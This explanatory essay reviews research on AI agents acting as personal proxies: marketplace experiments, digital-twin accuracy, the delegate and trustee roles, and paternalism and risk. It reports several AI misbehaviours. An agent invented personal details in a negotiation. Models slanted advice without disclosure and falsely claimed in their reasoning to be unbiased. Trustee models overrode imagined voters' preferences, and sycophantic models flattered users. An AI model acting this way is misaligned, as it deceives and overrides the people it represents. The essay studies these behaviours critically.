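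Some employees had given their agents instructions about bargaining. One wanted his agent to be "nice and not a haggler" because it would be dealing with his colleagues, while another told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic found no detectable effect of aggressive instructions on whether items sold or what buyers paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic accounted for those prices, the difference shrank to about $1, which could easily have been chance.

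The agents did follow some instructions. One employee asked his agent to play an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it wrote all its listings and offers in that character. But telling agents to be tough didn't measurably change the price. A seller who wants more money may do better to give the agent a specific price, though people who named high prices may also have had better things to sell.

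The evidence on this is limited. Participants chose their own bargaining styles, so aggressive and friendly principals may have differed in other ways, and a sample of 69 people could be too small to detect a modest effect. Anthropic itself notes that its result is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform.

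### Weaker agents that nobody noticed

The choice of model had a clearer effect. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, only one of which led to real exchanges. In two of the test versions, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. When Opus sold an item in one version and Haiku sold it in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average, and the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

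The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily be chance, though some people may have seen a difference.

The survey also showed them their results from all four markets, which gave them more to compare than a principal normally has. Someone whose only proxy sells their bike for $38 never finds out that another would have got $65. As in the lottery experiment, people were poor judges of which agent served them better, so a principal's satisfaction is weak evidence that a proxy represents them well.

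Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel, measured how much an agent could learn from a short conversation. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade on their behalf. Each employee also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 for random guessing.

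Anthropic concluded that the book market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented, rather than because they traded badly. When it reran the trading dozens of times, the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. But a better model that can negotiate a lower price for a book still has no way of knowing whether its principal has already read it.

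### The second snowboard

One participant in Project Deal had almost exactly that problem. His agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that Claude had happened to form such an accurate model of his preferences.

It may have been partly luck, since this was one purchase among 186. But even if the agent judged his taste perfectly, the purchase was a poor one, because the agent didn't account for whether he needed a snowboard. How much a snowboard is worth to someone depends on what they already own. His first one lets him go snowboarding, and an identical second one adds little beyond a spare.

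A longer purchase history wouldn't necessarily have prevented this. A receipt for the first snowboard would have been excellent evidence that he liked that model, and an agent that read it only that way would have become more confident in its mistake. To avoid the mistake, the agent would have had to treat the receipt as a record that he already owned one.

Likewise, the traveller's proxy couldn't learn about her sick relative from her three cheap tickets. Her order for a refundable ticket reflects the illness even if she never mentions it, because she knew about it when she gave the order.

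An agent that doesn't know its principal's circumstances may also invent some. One agent in Project Deal, while arranging for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, explained a slow reply by saying that life had been busy with a move. Anthropic describes such details as confabulated and suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human online. The outing went ahead and the false detail did no harm, but a principal might have to answer for a similar statement made to a landlord or an insurer.

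The duplicate snowboard would have been much easier to prevent. If the agent had sent its owner a picture of it and asked "Shall I buy this?", he would have recognised it at once and said no, and the agent wouldn't have needed to know why.

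## How closely a model can imitate one person

The agent that bought the second snowboard relied on an interview with its principal that lasted less than ten minutes. Researchers who build digital twins usually collect much more information about each person, and they test the twin on questions that the person has already answered.

### Building and scoring a twin

To build and test a twin, most researchers collect a person's answers to many questions and hold some of them back. They put the rest into a language model's prompt, tell the model to answer as that person would, and compare its answers with the ones they held back.

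In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each person about their life and views on society. Participants then took a personality test, played games for real money and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about Americans' attitudes and circumstances. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

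An interview can contain the answer to a survey question. To prevent this, the team compared every survey question with every interview question and dropped the 27 that had a near match in the interview, leaving 150 survey questions. Some twins also had the person's answers to survey questions other than the ones they were predicting.

People sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again, so researchers often divide a twin's match rate by the person's own consistency. If someone repeats 80% of her answers two weeks later and her twin matches 68% of her answers, the twin scores 0.85. Park and colleagues' original result, from 2024, was about 0.85. In November 2026 they published a new analysis using Claude Opus 5.5. The last column of the table divides each match rate by participants' average consistency.

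| Source of the answers | Survey answers matched | Share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% on the adjusted scale without using any information about the individual. The interview twins scored 87%, which is only about halfway from that baseline to 100%, the score for matching a person's answers as well as the person did on retest. Twins with both sources got about two-thirds of the way.

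A twin's accuracy can also exceed the person's own consistency. Suppose someone gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and, at random, the other answer the rest of the time. Her answers on two occasions will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a model that always predicts her usual answer will be right 90% of the time. A twin that scores 100% on the adjusted scale can therefore still have room to improve.

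Even so, the model clearly learned something about individuals from the interviews, and much shorter ones might have worked nearly as well. After the team deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the interview twins still matched 67.1% of answers. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, which develops such simulations, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.

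### High accuracy without knowing the person

Two models can have the same accuracy even if only one of them distinguishes between individuals. Suppose an airline asks 100 travellers whether they would pay $15 to choose a seat, and ten say yes. A model that predicts "no" for everyone is right about 90 of them. A model that identifies five of the ten who would pay, but wrongly picks five others, is also right about 90.

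The two models differ in correlation, which measures how closely differences between the twins' answers follow differences between the people's answers. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. The model that finds five of the ten buyers has a correlation of 0.44. The model that always predicts "no" counts as 0 because its answers never differ.

Park and colleagues' first analysis includes a survey question on whether people would approve of a police officer striking someone who had verbally abused the officer. The interview twins matched 94% of the answers, but the correlation between their answers and people's actual answers was −0.01, because they couldn't identify the few people who disagreed with the majority.

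### The Funhouse Mirrors study

A larger set of new questions gave much weaker results. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (*Database Report*, 2025) had released Twin-2K-500, a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and finances. Peng, Gui and colleagues (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025) invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation, and gave the same questions to their digital twins.

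The studies measured 164 outcomes. Accuracy here depends on how close the twin's answer is to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 on a 1-to-7 scale when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. This measure is more lenient than counting exact matches, and random answers score 0.629.

| What the twin knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The full personal history | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
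| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between the full history and the demographic facts could easily be due to chance. The history did improve the twins' predictions of how people differ, raising the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

Correlation can improve without accuracy improving, because twins can rank people correctly and still get each person's answer wrong. Peng and colleagues imagine two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with only demographic facts might answer 3 for both. Twins with full histories might answer 3 and 5, which correctly shows who feels less in control but is still one point off each time. The right order might be enough for a company deciding which customers to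 contact first, but a proxy acts for one person, so it needs to get that person's answer right.

These twins ran on GPT-4.1, but the newer models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. The personal histories may also have contained too little relevant information. Even when Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the histories and up to 650 other people's answers to the same new question, its correlation stayed below 0.29.

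### Why the two studies differ

Park and colleagues' twins probably had easier questions. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion, family and work, as did the interviews. The interviews contained explicit answers to about one in ten of the survey questions and gave some basis for inferring another four in ten. For example, a twin could infer that a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work.

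Related survey questions helped too. The survey asks about abortion in several different circumstances, and a person's answer about one is a good guide to their answers about the others. When the team removed the whole block of questions around the one being predicted, in an earlier run with 100 participants and an older model, the accuracy of twins built from survey answers fell from 64% to 60%.

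Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, also got good results when twins had a broad record from the same survey that supplied the test questions. They used a long-running German household panel, held back 183 questions and reached a correlation of 0.59 with their best method. A personal proxy may therefore do well on decisions that resemble those in its records. Unusual decisions are harder to predict and more likely to involve circumstances the records leave out.

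Even with both the interview and the survey answers, Park and colleagues' twins were no more accurate at predicting participants' choices in economic games than a guess of the average choice for everyone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for these twins, 0.28 for the average choice, and 0.27 for twins with demographic facts alone. The games are more like a proxy's work than an opinion survey is, because participants' choices affected how much money they received.

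### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues found five ways in which twins systematically differed from the people they represented. Twins were too alike, with answers that varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They also relied on stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin given a person's full history was on average 0.252 away from that person, but only 0.132 away from a twin given only the person's demographics.

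Better data and a newer model may reduce both problems. When Park and colleagues ran similar tests, twins built from interview and survey answers agreed with the person they imitated 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. Twins built from demographic facts agreed with the person 61% of the time and with the generic simulation 75% of the time.

The third distortion is that twins represent some groups less accurately than others. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, so average accuracy could mislead a principal with less education or unusual opinions. In Park and colleagues' study, the richer data reduced the accuracy gaps by education and income until they were no larger than the differences in how consistently those groups answered on retest, but the gap by religious attendance grew.

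Twins also give opinions that the people they represent don't share. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' answers were more accepting of hiring algorithms, described online targeting as less intrusive, and showed more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare than those people's own answers did. A proxy that treated online targeting as less intrusive than its principal does might consent to tracking that the principal would refuse.

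Finally, the twins were more rational and had more factual knowledge than the people they imitated. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly where people made mistakes. They also didn't show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar, better one more appealing. But they were more likely to show the published human bias when an experiment was famous. They reproduced people's tendency to stick with a default option in a classic experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the classic one.

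Engineers used the term "digital twin" for models of physical products long before anyone applied it to language models. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) object that researchers extended the metaphor to individual people without rigorously analyzing whether it fits. Peng and colleagues suggest calling today's systems "comparative profiles" instead.

### When twins can replace human answers

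A digital twin that represents its original badly can still be useful to a researcher who only wants an average across people. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) examine how far twins' answers can reduce the number of people a study needs without making its conclusions unreliable.

Researchers could shuffle the twins' answers at random among the participants without changing the average, even though the answers would no longer be matched to the right people. A small sample of human answers can correct an error that all the twins share, such as answering one point too high, but it can't supply missing information about how the participants differ from one another.

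Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 behavioural studies from the Twin-2K-500 data and added a study of political partisans, where they expected personal information to help more. The digital twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which individuals differed from the average. Newer models and richer information improved some results but didn't reliably reduce the number of human answers needed.

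Errors in predicting individuals are a greater problem for a proxy than for a researcher. If digital twins overestimate what half of a study's participants would pay for a hotel and underestimate it for the other half, the errors may cancel out in the average. But if a traveller's proxy overpays for her room by $60, an opposite error by someone else's proxy doesn't help her.

### The Personal Imitation Game

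In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can pass for someone in conversation, which surveys don't show. They used a version of Alan Turing's imitation game in which three people who know one another chat by text for up to ten minutes. One chats as himself, another pretends to be him, and the third decides which is which. To stop players from asking about shared memories, the researchers gave them topics such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper.

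In 30 rounds with only human players, the judges identified the right person 17 times, which isn't reliably better than guessing. The team then built an AI impersonator of the lead author. It could draw on an archive of 434,085 messages to and from him, personality test results, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. The judges were friends who had known him for two to 13 years, and they didn't know an AI was playing.

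When the AI competed with a friend who was also imitating the author, judges took the AI for the author in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the author himself, they chose the author in 13 of 20. Either result could easily be chance. The author was also handling two chats at once in his rounds, which may have made him seem less like himself. So the experiment doesn't establish whether the AI imitates him better than his friends do, or whether he is more convincing as himself than the AI is. The AI ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is well behind current models.

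The friends' comments are more informative. They noticed that the AI used too many emojis and used one of the author's favourite phrases early in a conversation, when he usually saves it for the end. When a player called it incompetent, it didn't respond, although the author would have pushed back. This may be partly because the prompt told the model to stay on topic. Too many emojis are harmless in a proxy, but a proxy that doesn't push back could commit its principal to a bad deadline, as with the imagined twin that softened Maya's objections.

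### What a perfect copy would leave unsettled

Wellyanto and colleagues distinguish personal agents, which replicate someone, from personalised agents, which are tools adapted to someone. A proxy that books flights only needs to be a personalised agent, and a perfect replica might do the job worse.

Suppose the traveller always books in the last week before a trip, pays about $90 more than she would have a month earlier, and complains about it every time. She tells her proxy to book a flight to Lisbon and lets it choose when to book. A perfect copy of her would wait until the last week and pay the extra $90, so booking early would be an error by every measure of fidelity.

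Her complaints suggest that the habit is a mistake, but they don't prove it. She may like to keep her dates open and also dislike the consequences. As Armstrong and Mindermann showed, even a complete account of what she does wouldn't be enough to determine whether the habit is a mistake or a preference.

A twin that is more rational than its original may solve this only in part. If the traveller would fall for a decoy fare and her twin wouldn't, she probably benefits. But in the economic games, the rational choice means the one that earns the most money. In the dictator game, for example, a player receives some money and decides how much to give to someone else. A player who gives half away may be generous rather than irrational. Park and colleagues found that their twins leaned more towards maximising earnings than people did, and that richer personal data didn't correct this. A proxy with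 the same tendency could save its principal from a decoy fare but leave a smaller tip than she would want.

Even a perfect copy would need the traveller's permission to act, since correctly predicting that someone would consent is different from getting their consent. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest giving twins full autonomy only for low-stakes tasks and requiring a person's approval for financial commitments and legally binding decisions. They add that separate software has to enforce these limits, because people can manipulate a model into ignoring its prompt.

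### Asking the twin to reflect

A defender of digital twins could reply that the system doesn't have to act on the twin's first prediction. Before booking, it could have the twin predict whether the traveller would later be glad she had waited until the last week. If the twin has learned her values as well as her habits, this second prediction might show which habits she would disown. This would be one way to estimate what Gabriel calls informed preferences.

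Indirect evidence suggests that information about a person's values helps a model imitate them a little better, but that further reasoning about the same information may not. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that letting models reason before they answered made them better at ranking people but no more accurate. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) had a model turn the survey histories of 100 people from Twin-2K-500 into written profiles. Adding a section on what each person valued raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points, mostly on questions about prices. Letting the model infer more about the person from the same answers brought no significant improvement.

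Those experiments scored ordinary survey answers, and second thoughts may be harder to predict. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on questions where one answer was more socially desirable, and the twins seemed inclined to give that answer. "Would you rather have planned ahead?" is such a question. A model could answer yes for almost anyone, so a yes from the traveller's twin reveals little about her.

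In a better test, people would review a month of their own decisions and mark the ones they would change. Researchers would withhold those marks and ask both the person's own twin and somebody else's twin to predict them, as in Wang and colleagues' shuffling argument. If the stranger's twin did equally well, the person's own twin would only be repeating advice that suits most people.

A twin that passed would still have no information about a relative who fell ill yesterday, but it could help the proxy decide what to raise with the traveller. Peng and colleagues similarly suggest that twins are more promising as well-informed advisers than as copies. For example, the proxy might tell her that booking late has cost her about $90 a trip and offer to book this one now. She might agree, which would give the proxy permission, or say that keeping her dates open is worth $90 to her, which her bookings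 alone couldn't show.

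## Acting on a person's wishes or for their good

Suppose the traveller sincerely says that keeping her dates open is worth $90 to her. Her proxy can see that the $90 would go on a credit card she is struggling to pay off. Her wishes are now clear, but the proxy might still calculate that she would be better off booking early.

Political theorists distinguish between a delegate, who does what the represented person has said to do or would do themselves, and a trustee, who acts on their own judgement of what is good for that person.

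### Burke and the electors of Bristol

The best-known defence of the trustee is Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given on 3 November 1774. A colleague had told the voters that their instructions should bind the members they sent to Parliament. Burke replied that a member should give great weight to the voters' wishes and always put their interests before his own. But the member also owed them his judgement, Burke said, and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

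Burke conceded that if government were only a matter of will, the voters' will should prevail. But he thought it was a matter of reason, and that it therefore made no sense for voters to decide before the debate, perhaps 300 miles from the people who would hear the arguments. He also held that a member of Parliament should serve the whole nation, even against the local interest of Bristol, his own constituency.

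These reasons are much weaker when the representative acts for one person. The choice of whether to keep dates open is largely a matter of what the traveller wants, so Burke's concession favours her. The proxy has no nation's good to weigh against hers, and it can send her the arguments in seconds. His point about deciding before the debate does count against standing instructions, because she gives them before later news arrives. But the proxy can pass the news on and let her decide again.

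Burke also says little about what is good for an individual. Hanna Pitkin points out in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that he mostly had in mind broad interests such as trade and agriculture, which he treated as existing apart from the people they affected.

Pitkin didn't think theorists should choose between the delegate and the trustee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, she wanted representatives to be free to act on their own understanding of people's interests, but she also wanted the people to remain able to authorise them and hold them to account. She would judge representatives who went against people's preferences by the reasons they gave. *Political Representation* objects that she never adequately explained how to identify people's interests.

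A member of Parliament often has to give those reasons after the vote, because thousands of voters who disagree can't supply a single answer beforehand. The traveller is one person, so her proxy can give its reasons before it acts, and she can accept or reject them. People seem to want something like this. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 American adults about 45 everyday and work scenarios, respondents were willing to let AI agents do much of a task but wanted to keep oversight, approval or the final decision.

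### Voting for a hundred imaginary people

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested language models in each role. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans with varied incomes, religions and politics. Four models then voted on each person's behalf on ten contested policies, such as raising the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree, such as keeping fluoride in drinking water.

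As a delegate, a model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored how good each result would be for the person, from 0 to 100, and a formula turned the scores into a vote. In one version, the model gave each result a short-term and a long-term score, which the formula combined into a total, *U*:

*U* = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

Here α (alpha) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the short term counts. The trustee votes yes if *U* is higher for yes than for no.

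One of the imaginary voters, Maria, is a Republican manager at an arts organisation who looks after her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare because she believes in limited government. As her trustee, it gave a yes vote a short-term score of 55 and a long-term score of 70, and gave a no vote 75 and 50. The trustee votes yes if α, the weight on the short-term score, is below 0.5, and no if it is above 0.5. For example, if α is 0.2, yes gets 0.2 × 55 + 0.8 × 70, or 67, and no gets 55. If α is 0.8, yes gets 58 and no gets 70.

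Maria's biography doesn't determine the right value of α. Whoever sets α chooses how much weight to give her next few years relative to later ones, and on this policy that choice decides her vote.

In the other version, the model scored six five-year periods, and each period counted α times as much as the one before. A high α therefore favours the long term here, but the short term in Maria's case.

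Fulay and colleagues found each model's default position by asking it about every policy without giving it a voter to represent. The table shows how often votes on the contested policies matched that default.

| | Delegate | Trustee favouring the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican voters, all models | 19% | 62% |
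| Independent voters, all models | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic voters, all models | 92% | 86% |

All four models moved towards their own defaults, which were mostly liberal, so the Republicans' votes changed most. Averaged across the models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Among the exceptions, Claude Sonnet supported a higher minimum wage more often as a trustee than as a delegate, although its default was to oppose one.

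On policies where experts agree, the trustees mostly moved towards the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Claude Sonnet's agreement with the experts rose by 17 percentage points and Claude Haiku's by 4. GPT-4o mini's agreement fell on average, because its answers about tariffs and genetically modified food changed with the wording.

### What the trustees' votes show

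The models' defaults nearly always matched the experts' view, so a trustee that ignored the voter and voted its default would still seem wiser when a question has a good answer and biased when it doesn't. A better test would use policies on which a model's default is wrong, to see whether reasoning about the voter's interests corrects it.

The contested votes could also have an explanation other than bias. Another imaginary voter, Margaret, is in poor health and supports her daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o gave her scores of 85 and 90 with a universal state pension and 50 and 40 without one, so her trustee votes yes whatever the value of α. As her delegate, the same model predicted that she would vote no because she believes in self-reliance. The scores may well be right about her finances, but people also vote for what they think is fair, and a score for personal benefit largely leaves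 out principles that cost the voter money.

The study's main limitation is that no real person judged any of these votes. A model wrote the biographies and models predicted the preferences, so the study can't establish whether someone like Margaret would vote no, or whether she would be grateful to a trustee who voted yes. The trustees also produced numerical scores while the delegates answered directly, which may explain some of the difference between them. All four models are now old, and the policies were American.

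Real people judged their AI representatives in an experiment reported in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), although it didn't compare delegates with trustees. The 746 participants helped to divide budgets among AI safety priorities in three ways. On average, they gave 7.6 out of 10 to joining a discussion with AI agents, 6.9 to sending an agent to speak for them after it had interviewed them, and 6.1 to giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone.

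Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, but these judgements explained almost none of their preference for taking part themselves, so a more accurate agent might not have satisfied them. Participants changed their preferred budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points after sending an agent and 15.4 after joining the discussion. Burke was right that people may change their minds once they hear the arguments, so a proxy has reason to report those arguments to its principal. A trustee who decides alone would deprive her of the chance to reconsider.

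### Overriding someone for their own good

The argument for a trustee starts from the fact that people often want things that harm them. The traveller may care far more about getting out of debt than about keeping her dates open, but still choose open dates because that freedom is immediate and the debt is distant. If the proxy can prevent serious harm without burdening her much, a defender of trusteeship would say that loyalty requires it to act. A friend who hides a drunk guest's car keys seems to do something similar.

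The usual objection is that this is paternalism, interfering with someone's choice for their own good. Thoma notes in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that imposing a choice is paternalistic only if the choice was legitimately the person's to make, as the traveller's choice of dates is.

Whether the interference is justified depends partly on why the traveller is choosing badly. If she doesn't know what late booking costs her, the proxy can tell her. The drunk guest can't think clearly, and may well be glad of the interference the next morning. English law reserves its best-interests test for people who lack the mental capacity to decide for themselves. If the traveller is sober, knows the figures and still wants to wait, an override would rest only on the proxy's view that she weighs money and freedom wrongly. That is hard to defend, because what is good for her depends partly on how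 much each matters to her.

She could also ask for a trustee. *Position* (2026) calls for language models optimised for their users' well-being, and accepts that such models risk being paternalistic. It proposes that users choose how the model relates to them, see a short reason whenever it pushes back, and keep the power to override it. It concedes that opting in doesn't remove all paternalism. Still, a traveller who had asked her proxy to resist late bookings would have little reason to complain when it did. Because she could override it, the proxy would act as a trustee only when she wasn't paying attention, and would otherwise be an adviser.

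### When a model's opinions pass as the person's interests

A trustee also needs to keep its own opinions separate from its estimate of what is good for someone. Recent evidence from AI advice-giving suggests that current models often fail to do this and seldom disclose it.

In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 contested questions on subjects from public policy to etiquette. They first forced each model to pick a side and treated that choice as its position. In new conversations, a user leaned towards one side of a hypothetical case and asked for help thinking it through. The replies one-sidedly criticised the user's position 46% of the time when the model had picked the other side, and 16% of the time when it had picked the same one. Of the replies that criticised the user's position, 85% never disclosed that the model had a view.

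On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra and two other models mostly followed the user, Grok 4.6 pushed its own side, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. Every model pushed its position more than four times as hard on moral questions as on policy. Because the models differ, a principal who changes provider may get a different view of her own good even if she hasn't changed. Other language models scored the replies, and no real users took part, so the study doesn't measure how much such advice would change anyone's mind.

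The slant can also affect factual estimates. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that models' values influence the information they give on practical questions whose answers are hard to check. When making rough numerical estimates, Claude models falsely claimed in their written reasoning to be unbiased, while Qwen models explained how their values had affected the answer. A score of 70 out of 100 for Maria's long-term well-being is also hard to check, so it could be slanted in the same way.

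This weakens the advice to inform people instead of overriding them, because a proxy can steer the traveller by choosing which facts she sees, even though she formally makes the decision. One safeguard is to ask the proxy for the best case on each side. When Pradhan and colleagues asked six models to argue for a particular side, all six argued either side at nearly full strength, and their own positions barely showed.

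### Flattery

Defenders of the trustee can reply that deference has dangers too. Burke ended his speech by promising the voters a faithful friend, adding "a flatterer you do not wish for". Many people do seem to like flattery from chatbots. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people talked to AI models about conflicts with other people. Some of the models were sycophantic, meaning that they flattered users and agreed with them too readily. People who used these models became less willing to repair the conflict, yet they trusted the models more and were more likely to want to use them again. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's perspective.

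A proxy could do more damage than a chatbot, because it can act on the view it has just encouraged. Suppose the traveller argues with her brother over the cost of a shared holiday and tells her proxy to write to him and cancel the trip. A flattering proxy agrees that he is being unreasonable and sends the message. This makes the quarrel worse and leaves her more convinced that she was right.

But a proxy can obey its principal without flattering her. It could point out that her brother's last message offered to pay half, ask whether she still wants to cancel, and send the message if she does. The evidence on sycophancy is a good reason to build proxies that disagree openly with their principals, but a much weaker reason to build proxies that overrule them, because the harm in these experiments came from what the models told people and what they left out.

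### The user's attitude to risk or the designer's

Even a proxy meant only to carry out the traveller's wishes must decide how much risk to take for her, and she may never have told it how much she would accept. Thoma, a philosopher, asks whether an artificial agent should act as a proxy for its individual user or for people who control many agents at once, such as designers and regulators. She calls this the "moral proxy problem" and shows that the answer matters most when choices involve risk.

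In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but many people would choose the first, and Thoma thinks that is neither irrational nor immoral. Suppose, though, that a designer has to settle 100 such choices at once. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100, so the cautious policy looks unreasonable from the designer's position.

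Designers normally build agents to achieve the best average result, which suits their position. This can allow some caution about money, because losing $300 hurts more when someone has little left. But it rules out any further caution, such as preferring certainty in the rescue case, where every life counts equally.

Thoma sees drawbacks on both sides. If agents adopt their users' caution, the total results will almost certainly be worse. If they adopt the designer's attitude, companies or governments gain control over choices that individuals used to make, and users may feel responsible for decisions they would never have endorsed. Reasonable people disagree about risk, which she considers a promising reason to let users decide, and a personal risk setting could let them do so. She is also attracted to a principle that a designer who doesn't know a user's attitude should adopt the most cautious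 one that is still reasonable.

For a personal proxy, the designer's case is weaker than in the rescue example. If travel insurance costs $40 and a traveller has a 10% chance of losing $300 without it, going uninsured saves her $10 on average. A provider whose proxies never bought insurance would almost certainly save its customers about $1 million in total over 100,000 independent trips, each by a different customer. But the total matters less here than it does when lives are being saved, because about 10,000 customers would lose $300 each, and the others' savings would not compensate them.

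The averages become more relevant to the traveller if she makes the same choice often. Over 20 trips, insurance would cost her $800, while going without it would cost $600 on average. Even then, without insurance she would have about a 32% chance of having to cancel three or more times and losing at least $900. Her proxy could give her these figures once, ask whether she wants insurance, and follow her answer on later trips. If she pays the extra $200 for peace of mind, she isn't making a mistake that the proxy needs to correct.

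## Earlier wishes against present ones: advance directives

While the traveller has capacity, she can change her mind about insurance whenever she likes, and her proxy should follow the new instruction. If dementia or a severe mental illness takes away her capacity, she may still express wishes that conflict with what she asked for when she was well, and she can no longer settle the conflict herself.

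Many people write advance directives for a time when they can't make their own decisions. These are easiest to apply when the patient is permanently unconscious, because she has no present wishes that could conflict with the document. They are much harder to apply when she is awake, confused and apparently enjoying her life.

### Dworkin's argument about Margo

In 1991 Andrew Firlik described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. *Advance decisions, dementia and subsequent inconsistent behaviour* (Christie, 2019) recounts that Margo said she enjoyed reading, but her bookmark jumped from one random page to another. She painted the same abstract picture again and again. She claimed to remember Firlik when he visited, though she never used his name, and she loved her peanut butter and jelly sandwiches.

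Ronald Dworkin took up her case in *Life's Dominion* (1993) and imagined that Margo, before she became ill, had told doctors not to treat any other life-threatening disease if she developed Alzheimer's. If she then caught pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure, Dworkin thought the doctors should respect her directive and let her die.

He distinguished two kinds of interest. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as enjoying a meal or avoiding boredom. Critical interests concern whether what one values becomes real, such as a parent's interest in a child's success. *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* uses golf to illustrate the difference. A casual golfer doesn't think people who dislike golf are making a mistake, whereas people whose critical interests go unmet are worse off.

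According to Agnieszka Jaworska's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin held that critical interests can outlast a person's awareness of them. A sailor's friends can preserve the wooden boat he loved for his sake after he dies, but it would be pointless to give a grown woman dolls because she enjoyed them as a child. Margo's interest in avoiding what she saw as an undignified end is like the sailor's interest in his boat, so doctors can still serve it after she has forgotten it.

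Dworkin thought a person's earlier wishes should override her present ones only once she had lost the capacity for autonomy altogether, meaning the ability to act on preferences and convictions that are truly her own. Being unable to make a complicated medical decision was not enough. Even after she lost that capacity, he thought, the interests she had once chosen for herself remained her most important ones, so respect for her autonomy and concern for her good would both favour following the directive.

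The boat example makes this look easier than it is, because preserving the boat takes nothing from the dead sailor, while withholding antibiotics would end a life Margo is enjoying. Someone could agree that her earlier interest still counts but deny that it outweighs that loss. A directive may also express something other than a critical interest. If Margo had signed hers because she feared years of misery, her contentment would have removed the reason for it.

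### Dresser's objections

Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, objected that a decision about care can affect only the patient's present and future. It may be sad that Margo's earlier wishes go unfulfilled, but doctors can't change the past, so they should do what is best for Margo as she is now. Dworkin's boat example is a fair reply to the claim that past interests can never matter now, but it leaves open how much weight doctors should give them.

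Dresser also raised the possibility that severe dementia replaces one person with another. On one theory of identity, links such as memories, beliefs and desires make someone the same person over time. If dementia destroys enough of these links, the directive would be one person's instruction about another person's life.

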